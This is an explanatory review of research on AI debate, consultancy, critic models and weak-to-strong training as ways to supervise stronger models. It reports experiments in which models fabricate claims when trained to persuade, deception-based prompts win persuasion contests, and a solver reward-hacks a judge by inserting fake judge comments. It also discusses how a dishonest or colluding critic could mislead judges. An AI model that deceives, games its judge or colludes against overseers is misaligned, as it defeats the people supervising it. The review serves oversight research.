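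Debate loses its advantage when the judge can read the story. The model judge scored 92.5% with the full text, about 17 points more than after a debate, and Kenton and colleagues likewise found that debate did not beat a judge who could read the article. Khan and colleagues applied the formula for performance gap recovered (PGR), with the judge alone as the floor and the judge with the story as the ceiling, and found that debate closed about 60% of the gap.

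These experiments are useful if the story represents material a supervisor has no time to read, such as a large scientific literature. In the human debates, judges came within about 8.5 points of the estimated ceiling after seeing at most a few hundred words of quotations. But in science there may be no single trusted text to check quotations against, and a model's answers may draw on information it can't cite.

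### A gap in information and a gap in ability

Hiding the story from the judge creates an information gap: the judge lacks certain facts but could understand them if somebody supplied them. In an ability gap, a person has the information but can't evaluate it. For example, someone with no training in mathematics can read every line of a proof and still be unable to tell whether it works.

Kenton and colleagues make the same complaint about the hidden-text design, since superhuman systems will probably reason better than people as well as know more. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that hiding information does not weaken the judge's reasoning. In Khan and colleagues' main experiment, the model judge could not read the text but was otherwise as capable as the debaters.

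The researchers also tried debate without hiding anything from the judge. When GPT-4 argued both sides of exam questions, the weaker Claude 2 judged no more accurately than it did alone. The researchers suspected that Claude 2 was not good enough at weighing the arguments. On a set of very hard science questions, the debaters seemed to know too little to make a persuasive case. These were side experiments with models that are now old, but they are a reason not to assume that a judge who can pick out the right quotation can do the same with proofs.

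### Lying on instruction

One of the two debaters always has to defend a wrong answer, so the judge has to deal with selective quotation and misleading interpretations. The debater is instructed to do this, and current models are not always good at it. Khan and colleagues gave both sides nearly identical prompts because a model that knows it is defending the wrong answer is more likely to concede, but some conceded anyway. If the wrong side always conceded, the judge would always be right, and the judge's accuracy would not measure how well debate exposes lies. In Michael and colleagues' consultancies, people arguing for a wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time, while GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time.

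Assigning the answers also ensures that one debater argues for the truth and tries to win. But with two copies of a misaligned model, the copy assigned the true answer could argue for it badly on purpose if the false answer served an aim they shared. Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models, and Radhakrishnan lists a test against models that scheme against their developers as a possible next step.

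Consultancy also penalises a trusting judge more than ordinary use of a model would, because the consultant argues for a false answer half the time. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested a more ordinary situation, with no hidden story. They gave 192 people difficult questions on which GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, and told them that it was usually but not always correct. Everyone could chat with the model, and half the participants first read its arguments for both answers. Reading both sides made no difference to overall accuracy, but it helped on the questions GPT-4 got wrong. Those are the questions that matter for supervising a misaligned model, although GPT-4's errors on them were not deliberate.

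### Evidence since 2024

Later experiments with hidden text have also found that judges are more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and that they are more accurate when debaters are more persuasive. The effect of persuasiveness is usually smaller than in Khan and colleagues' experiment. When Arnesen and colleagues trained a small Llama model to win debates on QuALITY, the judge's accuracy rose by four points, but training consultants to persuade brought no such improvement. Kenton and colleagues also found a smaller benefit from stronger debaters.

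Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, reported a much closer relationship between ratings and judge accuracy. They used a fixed model and repeatedly rewrote the prompts that told it how to argue, keeping those that won most often. In one run with a small Qwen model, the correlation was 0.892. That run used only ten questions, and the researchers deliberately kept one group of prompts bad, which probably strengthened the correlation. In another run, prompts based on rational argument led for most of the 20 rounds of selection, but prompts based on deception overtook them in the last two. The starting prompts in the deception group included "You lie" and "You invent data". Reedi and colleagues concluded that developers should not optimise for persuasion alone.

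Other researchers have tested debate on questions about which judges already have opinions, instead of on stories the judges cannot read. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancies.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had Claude Opus 4.5 debate unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, with 507 people as judges across five experiments. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken view of the topic. Debate raised individual judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy did not raise it. This supports debate as a way to correct people's mistakes, but 57.6% is not far above chance and well below the 88% that human judges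 reached on QuALITY. Among model judges, accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% for GPT-5.2 but fell from 85.3% to 78.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, though the drop was not quite statistically significant.

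## Debate experiments in which the judge sees the whole problem

When the judge can read everything the debaters can, the debaters cannot help by quoting a hidden passage, so any improvement has to come from their arguments. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested debate with and without hidden text. They turned nine existing tests into two-answer questions and sampled 128 from each. In three of the tests, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. In five others, the judge and debaters had the same text. These five consisted of exam questions from MMLU, very hard science questions, school mathematics, formal logic, and questions that tempt people to repeat popular misconceptions. The ninth test used images, which the judge could also see.

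Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides. The judges, from weakest to strongest, were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro (about equally good), and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. When the article was hidden from the judge, every judge except Gemma was more accurate after a debate than alone. On the five text tests with nothing hidden, only GPT-3.5 was more accurate with a debate (p = 0.037, which is weak evidence with four judges tested). Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference, and Gemma and Gemini 1.5 Pro were more accurate alone. Debate beat consultancy on these tests, but the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

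Kenton and colleagues consider the two middle judges the most informative, because Gemma was probably too weak to learn much from a debate and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. If they are right, debate gave little or no help to a judge who could see the whole problem.

To find out why, Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly. In 11 of the 12 debates about formal logic, the judge made a logical error, although the debater with the correct answer often pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. In half of the 12 debates about popular misconceptions, the question was ambiguous and the debater with the wrong answer chose a reading that supported its answer. The researchers suspect that training had prepared these models to answer questions directly but not to weigh a debate. Longer debates did not help, and asking the judge to reason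 in writing before deciding either made no difference or lowered accuracy.

### A critic who may agree

Debaters in those experiments had to defend whichever answer they were given. In *Inference-time generative debates on coding and reasoning tasks for scalable oversight*, Elasky and Nakasako (2026) let strong models choose their own positions, and debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. When both participants were wrong, judges tended to accept whatever sounded plausible, and reading a debate made them more likely to do so.

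Some of the judges' apparent mistakes were errors in the answer key. On BigCodeBench, a collection of Python tasks, judges who read a debate accepted 90% of the programs that failed the automatic tests, compared with 30% for judges who saw no arguments. One task asked for a series of dates including both the first and last day, so 1 to 10 January should give ten dates, but the test accepted only nine. Both strong models wrote programs that gave ten, and the judge was marked wrong for accepting them. Elasky and colleagues later put all 1,140 tasks through an automated review, which flagged problems in 57% of them.

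For their main experiment, in May 2026, they chose tasks with more reliable answer keys. One set was 976 competitive programming problems from CodeContests+, where a program is correct if it passes hidden tests. The other was 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other, then apply it to a new grid without getting a single cell wrong. The procedure, which they call proposer-critic debate, works like this:

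1. A strong model, the proposer, writes an answer.
2. A second copy of the same model, the critic, reads the answer and decides whether to agree or disagree with it.
3. The proposer and the critic each make two speeches, speaking at the same time in each round.
4. A weaker model, the judge, reads the problem, the answer and the speeches, and marks the answer correct or incorrect.

They compare this with open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its answer without a critic. Neither procedure requires anyone to argue for an answer they believe is wrong.

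| Task | Strong model (share solved alone) | Judge (share solved alone) | Critic's lead over the judge | Gain from debate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +19 | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +16 | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | +12 | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
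| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | −6 | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | +1 | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

The last two columns are in points of macro-F1, a score that weights the "correct" and "incorrect" labels equally. The critic's lead is the critic's macro-F1 minus that of a judge who sees only the problem and the answer, calculated from the error counts that Elasky and colleagues published. Debate helped on three pairings and made no measurable difference on the other two, where the experiment could have detected a gain of about three to five points.

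The 14-point gain on the larger Qwen pairing depended partly on the judge's instructions. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to work through an example independently. With a simpler prompt, the gain fell to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues treat as the more reliable estimate. With the original prompt and a judge as large as the debaters, the gain was 3.3 points, and with both changes it was 1.9 and no longer statistically significant. In these reruns, macro-F1 stayed between 0.83 and 0.85 after a debate but rose from 0.69 to as much as 0.82 after consultancy. The size of the gain therefore depends heavily on how badly the judge does without a critic. Elasky and colleagues did not repeat the puzzle experiments with the simpler prompt, so those gains might shrink too.

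### Two conditions for a useful critic

Models were better at checking answers than at finding them on all five pairings, including the two on which debate did not help, so this advantage alone does not explain when critics are useful. Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

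In one example, the program had to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes added up to a given total, or report that this was impossible. The proposer's code treated n as the smallest possible total, but the smallest is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge accepted the program after it passed the sample inputs and one trivial case. When the critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge tried a tree with three nodes and a total of 3, saw that the total had to be at least 5, and rejected the program.

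In another case, a program written by gpt-oss-120B gave the wrong output when its input was 0, and the critic said so. The judge had the information it needed to reject the program. Instead, it wrote a table of test cases in which it wrongly stated that the program had a special rule for 0, and it accepted the program with 99% confidence.

The researchers had Claude Opus read samples of the judges' correct verdicts to measure how often the judges checked the answer themselves. In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge had done so in at least 91% of the sampled verdicts after debate. The gpt-oss judge checked the answer in 82% of its correct verdicts after consultancy but only 31% after debate, and the rate for Qwen3-4B fell from 67% to 53%. No person has checked Claude's ratings, but the drop for gpt-oss is too large to be sampling error.

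The experiment supports the condition about the critic's ability better than the condition about checking. In the pairings where debate helped, the judge's macro-F1 after hearing the critic was within three points of the critic's own. For example, the judge in the larger Qwen pairing scored 0.66 when it saw only the answer and 0.85 after the critic's opening statement, while the critic scored about 0.86. A judge that copied the critic's verdict without checking it would have gained about as much. No pairing combined a clearly better critic with a judge that rarely checked, so whether checking was necessary cannot be determined from the results.

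General capability could also explain which pairings benefited from debate. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that the two conditions are "themselves capability properties", only more specific than the share of tasks a model can solve. The three pairings that benefited were also the most capable, and the blog post *When does debate help a weak judge?* describes the result as debate helping once the judge is above a capability threshold. The type of task could matter too, since both puzzle pairings benefited but only one of the three programming pairings did. Five pairings are too few to separate these explanations, and Elasky and colleagues present theirs as a hypothesis. In a later version of the post, they report that the same three pairings also improved on mathematics.

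They recommend testing whether the critic beats the judge on a small set of labelled examples before relying on debate. That is practical for programming, but not for tasks that no supervisor can check.

### Fewer wrong answers accepted

Judges who read a debate accepted fewer wrong answers than judges who read only the proposer's defence, and they did not reject more correct ones. As a share of all questions, accepted wrong answers fell from 16.0% to 8.7% for the larger Qwen pairing, from 18.3% to 8.3% for Gemini and from 27.7% to 18.5% for Opus.

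Most of the proposers' answers were correct, so a judge could score well overall while still accepting many of the wrong ones. After a debate, the judges accepted about a third of Qwen's wrong answers, 22% of Gemini's and 47% of Opus's. Those rates would matter more with a misaligned model that gave wrong answers more often.

Part of the improvement comes from the critic offsetting some of the harm done by the proposer's defence, which helped the judge recognise correct rules but also made wrong ones more convincing. When the Opus judge saw only the answer to a puzzle, it wrongly accepted 16.0% and wrongly rejected 21.0%, again as shares of all questions. When it also saw the proposer's defence, it wrongly accepted 27.7% and wrongly rejected 2.5%.

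Nearly all of the gain from debate came from the critic's opening statement. On the three pairings where debate helped, judges gave the same verdict with or without the later speeches on 94% to 99% of questions. Adding a second consultant, who independently wrote and defended another answer, brought no significant improvement on the larger Qwen pairing, so extra text alone doesn't explain the gain. The useful part of the procedure is therefore closer to a single review than to a debate. Rebuttals also added little in the hidden-text experiments.

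Elasky and colleagues note that rebuttals might still be useful in training, which they did not test. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael similarly says of the field as a whole that experiments have shown supervisors can become more accurate, but the aim is to train models to be robustly truthful.

### Asking the strong models to agree

A weak judge may be unable to settle an expert dispute, however well each side argues. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (July 2026) had the strong models try to settle it themselves. They gave two different strong models expert-level multiple-choice questions from three tests and kept the 620 questions on which exactly one model was right. In the debate condition, each model defended its original answer for five rounds. In disagreement resolution, the models looked for the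 specific point on which they differed, and after each round each could keep its answer or adopt the other's. The models stopped when they agreed or after five rounds. A weaker model, either GPT-4o-mini or Gemma 3 4B, then gave the final answer.

| Accuracy | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
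| Two independent arguments | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Better strong model alone | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of test, judge and pair of strong models. The judge alone is a very low baseline because it had to choose from all the answer options, while judges in the other conditions saw only two answers, one of which was always correct. Picking one of those two at random would score 50%, and debate did no better than that. For GPT-4o and Claude, showing the judge two independent arguments worked better than having the models talk to each other.

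The strong models agreed on an answer in at least 96% of cases, and the judge accepted their joint answer in 605 of 607. The accuracy of disagreement resolution therefore measures almost entirely how often the two strong models agreed on the correct answer. On average, it was slightly lower than the accuracy of the better model alone, though a supervisor might not know which model was better.

Jiang and colleagues also ran a version in which each strong model was right about half the time, so following either one would score about 50%. Across the 12 combinations, disagreement resolution averaged about 59% and debate about 42%, so the disagreement-resolution conversations helped the models find the right answer. The advantage over debate depended on the judge's ability. With GPT-4o and Claude as the strong models, disagreement resolution was ahead by 6.3 points on average for the weakest judges,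 but debate was ahead by about three points for stronger ones.

Jiang and colleagues assume that the strong models follow instructions and reason reliably, and say that debate and disagreement resolution are "similarly vulnerable" to dishonest models. That would be true if both models were dishonest, but debate might be safer if only one were, because the honest model would keep objecting until the judge decided. In disagreement resolution, the dishonest model could win by persuading the honest one, and the judge would almost certainly accept their agreement. Jiang and colleagues call a false consensus an "agreement trap" and warn that it could lead people to rely too much on the result.

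### Sincere mistakes and deliberate ones

In the 2026 experiments, the wrong answers came from strong models that were trying to be right. The prompt for the programming task in Elasky and colleagues' experiment described it as a "COLLABORATIVE code review" and said that both participants could win if the solution was correct and the critic agreed. The scores from these experiments measure how well a critic and a judge can correct honest mistakes made by a cooperative model.

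Some of this would carry over to a model that gave wrong answers on purpose. If a program fails on an input, the judge can confirm the failure whether or not the bug was deliberate. Deliberate errors might be easier for an honest critic to catch. A critic that is a copy of the proposer is likely to share its misunderstandings, and the Opus critic agreed with about half the wrong answers it reviewed. But if the proposer knew its answer was wrong, an honest copy would probably know too.

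The critic might not be honest, though. In Elasky and colleagues' design, the critic is a copy of the model under supervision, so if a wrong answer served one of that model's aims, the critic might share the aim and agree with the answer. Judges whose scores closely follow the critic's would then have little protection. A dishonest proposer could also exploit how judges check puzzles. When judges accepted a wrong answer, they had nearly always adopted the proposer's rule and checked the answer against it.

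Dishonest critics could also invent objections to correct answers. Even the sincere critics mistakenly objected to correct programs on 3.0% to 10.7% of the programming problems. One left out a step while tracing a correct program, concluded that the program failed, and repeated the trace after the proposer pointed out the omission. The rate on puzzles was under 2%, probably because a judge can compare a claimed rule with several examples but cannot run a program.

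Experimenters can assign models false answers to defend, as Kenton and colleagues did, but the models have to be good at defending them. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* (Rein, 2024) describes an attempt to have people with no programming experience judge arguments about what a piece of code would output. The team dropped the project after two pilots, mainly because GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus did not argue competently enough for wrong answers to easy questions. Elasky and colleagues are interested in testing critics on the records of coding agents, where the critics would look for problems such as attempts to game a reward or cover up what the agent had done.

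## Experiments in which the strong model picks its answer or is trained to persuade

In most of the experiments so far, the experimenter decided which answer each model would defend. Outside an experiment, a model chooses what to say, and it may have learned to give false answers if they earned approval in training. Assigning the false answer can show whether a judge would catch it, but not whether the model would have chosen it.

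### The case for letting the model choose

Fabien Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, argued that a supervisor can let the model choose even if it is scheming, meaning that it secretly works against its developers. His version of open consultancy works like this:

1. The model picks one of two answers and writes a justification for it.
2. A non-expert judge reads the justification and estimates how likely the answer is to be correct.
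3. The model receives that probability as its reward in training.
4. On new questions, the supervisor accepts whichever answer the trained model picks.

Suppose the model can make the correct answer more convincing to the judge than the wrong one. Then even a scheming model loses reward whenever it argues for the wrong answer, so training pushes it towards the correct one.

Roger thinks open consultancy could sometimes beat debate. In one of his toy examples, the correct answer is slightly more convincing on average, but each argument's convincingness also varies in a way the model cannot predict. Suppose the average advantage is a fifth of the standard deviation of each argument's convincingness. A debate compares the two arguments once, so the correct answer wins only about 56% of the time. A model trained by open consultancy learns which answer earns more reward on average and picks it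 every time.

An open consultant can also work through a problem before committing to an answer. If only a long calculation can settle a mathematical question, a debater who shows it will help the other side half the time. Roger estimated a 70% chance that open consultancy with reinforcement learning would beat debate on the QuALITY reading test.

Akbir Khan, whose team ran the largest of the early hidden-text debates, objected in a reply to *Open consultancy* that how convincing an argument is depends on the procedure. A non-expert might accept a plausible argument that √3 is rational, and might just as easily accept one that it is irrational. In a debate, the judge sees both and can accept only one. Khan therefore saw no reason to expect c(correct) to be higher than c(wrong) in consultancy. If the wrong answer is easier to defend, a scheming model with a free choice would pick it every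 time, and random assignment would be safer. He thought open consultancy was a better baseline when the judge lacks time to check the model's work than when the judge lacks expertise.

Roger conceded that debate would probably work better for very capable models, but considered it an open empirical question when and on which tasks the difference would matter. Some evidence supports his premise. Consultants in the school mathematics experiment had a positive agent score difference (ASD), meaning they scored slightly higher when arguing for the truth. Roger also pointed out that consultants in Khan's experiments were more convincing when arguing for the correct answer, although the gap in win rates narrowed as they became more persuasive. These are averages, though, and could hide questions on which consultants do better by lying.

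A researcher behind the earlier consultancy experiments defended assigning the model's answer at random, because this stops a judge from scoring well just by believing the model. The researcher also argued that the fair comparison for open consultancy is a debate in which the model picks its answer too, because the reward for winning would shape that choice in real debate training. Roger agreed that this kind of debate would have the benefits of open consultancy.

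### Open consultancy and open debate without training

Kenton and colleagues tested both procedures in 2024 without training the models. They reused their existing consultancies, keeping those in which the assigned answer matched the one Gemini 1.5 Pro gave when asked directly. For open debate, they called the debater with that answer the protagonist and tracked how it did against a copy defending the other answer. The model's own answer was correct on 88% of questions with a hidden article, 84% of text questions with nothing hidden, and 71% of questions with images.

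Judges accepted the model's answer at least as often in open consultancy as in open debate. They were slightly more accurate in consultancy when the answer was correct, but much more accurate in debate when it was wrong and an opponent defended the correct one. Overall, judges were still more accurate with open consultancy on the hidden-article questions. On the other questions, the strongest judge was about equally accurate with both procedures, and weaker judges were more accurate with consultancy.

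These results are consistent because the model was usually right. If it is right on 84% of questions, losing one point of accuracy on those questions cancels a gain of about five points on the rest. At 88%, the same loss cancels a gain of about seven points. Open debate can therefore be much better at exposing errors and still have lower overall accuracy. Kenton and colleagues consider the cases where the model is wrong more important for training.

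After the researchers published these results, Roger commented that he wasn't surprised that open consultancy failed when the consultant believed something false. He regards it as a way to extract what a model believes, which cannot correct the model's sincere mistakes. He most wanted to know whether a model trained to be as convincing as possible would still argue for what it thinks is true. The researchers replied that they scored the judge's answer because they were interested in the feedback a consultant would get in training. They agreed that the consultant's accuracy would be a better measure of its own performance.

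The judge's accuracy on wrong answers indicates how often training would penalise a mistake the model already makes, but not which new mistakes the model would learn. This is because Gemini's answers came from direct questions, and it got no reward for choosing the side that was easier to defend. Roger suggested training a consultant that picks its own side, then adding a small reward for bad answers to see whether the pressure towards honesty would outweigh it.

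### People checking an answer the model has chosen

Recchia and colleagues ran two studies in which people assessed a model's own answers, knowing that the model was usually but not always right. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language that few people speak.

In the first study, half the participants read arguments for both answers, and each person answered four questions before and after chatting with GPT-3.5. In the second study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks. They saw GPT-4's answer and its reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes per question researching online without AI tools. Half also received a list of questions to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

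| Share of correct answers | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| People without the model | 55% (initial guesses) | 73% (10 extra people, with online research) |
| People with the model | 69% | 74% |
| People with the model and the extra help | 73% | 73% |
| Model alone | 75% | 75% |

The extra help made no significant difference to overall accuracy in either study. Participants in the first study would have done better by always accepting the model's answer, although they did move towards it less when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which a participant reached the correct answer to a question the model had previously got wrong. In 20, the model gave the correct answer during the conversation. In 40, the participant caught the model contradicting itself, worked out the answer from several replies, or did both. They warn that looking for contradictions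 would probably fail against a competently deceptive model.

In the second study, online research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, including in the group that could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer. The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. They suggest that participants who found support for any one of the model's claims became more confident in its conclusion. The list of research questions may have failed because many of the questions were unhelpful, since experts thought only about 40% of them were likely to help.

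A judge who knows which answer the model prefers may therefore be biased before any supervision begins. Random consultancy captures only part of this bias, because its judges know that the consultant may have been assigned its answer.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues and found that, on the MMLU exam questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the others. That would raise their accuracy without their judging the model's arguments, and the benefit would shrink as models came to know everything their users know.

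### Training a model to convince a judge

Wen and colleagues found that training on human feedback can teach a model tactics that no experimenter asked for. The effect on honesty can be larger when the reward depends only on persuasion. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes Qwen models that earned reward for changing a listener's belief. After 100 training steps, they were more persuasive but also made more things up. With a stubborn listener, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six on one set of tests. Models trained against a stubborn listener used false information at a rate of nearly 100%, compared with 73% for those trained against a neutral one. Making the judge harder to convince is therefore not enough to discourage lying, and may encourage it.

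In 2024, Arnesen and colleagues trained a model to debate an opponent. They used a variant of direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of outputs to make the preferred one more likely. They first trained a judge to give well-calibrated probabilities because, according to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the model judge in earlier work had accepted consultants' answers about 90% of the time. They measured the debater's skill by how often it beat versions of itself from other points in training. Debate training made the judge more accurate, but the experimenters still assigned the answers, so the model learned to defend whichever side it was given and could not learn which to choose.

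### Debate training on mathematics problems

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August 2026) reports a training experiment in which the model chose its own answers. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a model's verdicts replace human ratings. Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task.

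The strong model was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. The problems resembled those in a difficult American school mathematics competition. The judge alone could solve about 67% of the problems held back from training. The strong model started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

In the baseline, the model wrote a solution, the judge gave eight separate verdicts on it, and the model's reward was the share that accepted it. This is close to the training Roger had proposed for open consultancy. In the debate version, a second copy of the model wrote a short critique before the judge decided, and its reward was the share of verdicts that rejected the solution. The researchers trained both copies together. They also trained a model directly on the correct answers to estimate a ceiling.

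| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge who reads only the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge who also reads a critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The difference between the first two rows is about 45% of the gap to the ceiling. That percentage is uncertain, because the whole gap is less than five points and the ceiling comes from a single training run. The results after the peak matter more, because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training, which makes a method that holds its peak much safer to use. In the baseline, reward kept rising while accuracy fell and the judge's verdicts became less accurate. In debate, accuracy stayed near its peak and the judge's verdicts remained reliable for much longer.

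The baseline also partly answers Roger's question. At first, the model's success at convincing the judge tracked its success at solving the problem, but later it did not. The model learned to insert comments into its solutions written as if by the judge or a critic. It did this in about 90% of its solutions 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them later. During training, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. The experiment did not measure whether the model believed its wrong answers, so it can't show that the model learned to argue against its own beliefs.

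In early debate training runs without a word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think that critics will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They also describe a 2026 experiment by another team, in which a critic learned to win with spurious objections even as the solver became more accurate.

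Rebuttals had made almost no difference when researchers only prompted models to debate. In training, they did not help the ordinary judge, but they did help a judge that researchers had weakened by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting it to 50 words. With a rebuttal, the solver trained against this weaker judge became nearly as accurate as the one trained by debate against the ordinary judge. However, critics easily swayed the weaker judge by inventing quotations, and solvers answered in capital letters and accused the critic of misconduct.

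Instructions also mattered less after training. The default prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, much as the prompts in Elasky and colleagues' experiments allowed critics to agree. But the critic earned reward only when the judge rejected a solution, so it learned to find fault even with correct ones. A critic that behaves well when prompted may therefore behave differently after training, depending on what was rewarded.

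Training a critic to help the judge was also difficult. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when the researchers used the correct answers to reward it for doing so, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The judge may have changed its verdicts too rarely or too inconsistently for the critic to learn from them.

### Training a model that was told to be wrong

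The researchers also tested how training affects a solver told to give a wrong final answer. At first the solver followed the instruction, though sometimes clumsily, with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer" in its solution. As training continued, it stopped following the instruction and solved the problems, reaching about the same peak accuracy as a solver with the normal prompt. This happened both with and without a critic.

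With the weakened judge, a misleading critic kept reporting nonexistent errors throughout training, and the judge kept accepting them as real. The solver's accuracy still improved about as much as it did with a normal critic.

When a model is trained to persuade a judge, the judge faces whatever tactics earn the model more reward, including some that nobody anticipated, rather than the falsehoods that someone requested in a prompt. Training can therefore show whether the judge's errors are easy to exploit and whether giving the correct answer remains the easier way to win. This makes it a better guide than prompting to which falsehoods a model would come to choose under a particular judge.

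The mathematics experiment is weaker evidence about a model that already has aims of its own. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues call the instruction to be wrong a "relatively mild stress test" and leave models with learned misaligned behaviour to later work. The solver lost reward by following the instruction and had no other reason to keep giving wrong answers. Roger warned that open consultancy and debate could both fail if a few wrong answers were enough to cause a catastrophe before training had removed the behaviour. Roger also warned that they could fail if a model deliberately avoided trying good arguments, because training can only reinforce what a model already does some of the time. The solver must have given some correct answers early on despite its instructions, or training would have had little to reinforce.

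## Fine-tuning strong models on the labels of weak ones

In the mathematics experiment, a strong model was rewarded according to a judge's verdicts and learned to manipulate the judge. Weak-to-strong training gives the strong model less opportunity to do this, because the weak supervisor finishes labelling before the strong model starts learning. The strong model can copy the labels or depart from them, but it can't change them.

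In 2023, Burns and colleagues tried this on base models from the GPT-4 family. A base model has learned to predict text but has had no further training to follow instructions. The largest had used about ten million times as much computing power in training as the smallest. On the language tasks, the experiment worked like this:

1. The researchers split the examples in half and trained a small model on correct labels for the first half. This model became the weak supervisor.
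2. The weak supervisor labelled the second half. Each label was a probability, such as 0.7 that a proposed answer was correct.
3. The researchers trained a large model, the student, on those labels. They chose when to stop by checking its agreement with the weak labels on further examples.
4. They trained another copy of the large model on correct labels for the same task, which gave the strong ceiling.
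5. They tested all three models against the ground truth and calculated performance gap recovered (PGR).

Nothing in the third step tells the student that some labels are wrong.

### Language tasks, chess puzzles and human preferences

The researchers used three kinds of task. The first was a set of 22 language datasets on subjects such as science, common sense and ethics, all converted to yes-or-no questions. The second was finding the best first move in a chess puzzle. The third was reward modelling, in which the model predicts which of two ChatGPT replies a person preferred.

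| Task | PGR with plain training | Effect of a larger student | Most helpful addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | PGR rises | A confidence loss |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, over 40% at best when supervisor and student were close in size | PGR falls | A chain of intermediate models |
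| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never over 20% | PGR stays low | Extra training on the conversations |

Students did better than their supervisors in almost every combination of sizes, which is surprising for models trained only to imitate those supervisors. But PGR was lowest on reward modelling, the task closest to how developers train chatbots. Burns and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning from human feedback may scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. They measured only how well the reward model predicted preferences, and did not train a chatbot against it, which could have exploited the reward model's errors.

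The chess results also show a weakness in PGR, which uses the supervisor's performance as its baseline and doesn't account for what the student could do before fine-tuning. These models had seen many chess games in pretraining and could already solve some puzzles. Some students trained by much weaker supervisors solved fewer puzzles than the same model with no fine-tuning, so PGR can be near zero even when fine-tuning has made the student worse.

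The chain of intermediate models helped with chess because each step was smaller. A small model labelled puzzles for a slightly larger one, which labelled new puzzles for the next, and so on up to the largest. The same method brought only small gains on language tasks and none on reward modelling. Training the student first on the text of the conversations, without the human ratings, raised PGR on reward modelling by roughly 10 to 20 points.

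### How the confidence loss works

The largest improvement came from a change that lets the student trust its own opinion. In ordinary training, the loss is a penalty that grows as the student's prediction moves away from the weak label. The confidence loss replaces the weak label with a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's own verdict

The training target is a weighted average of the supervisor's label and the student's current prediction rounded to 0 or 1, where α is the weight on the student's rounded prediction. Suppose the supervisor gives an answer a 0.3 probability of being correct, while the student gives it 0.8. Training on the supervisor's label alone pulls the student's prediction down towards 0.3. If α is 0.75 and the student's prediction rounds to 1, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so training raises the student's prediction slightly.

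Burns and colleagues raised α gradually from zero over the first fifth of training, so the weak labels dominated at the start. They also set the rounding threshold so that half of each batch counted as "yes". This threshold stops the student from giving the same answer to every question, but it uses the fact that half the correct answers are "yes". It is also practical only when there are few possible answers.

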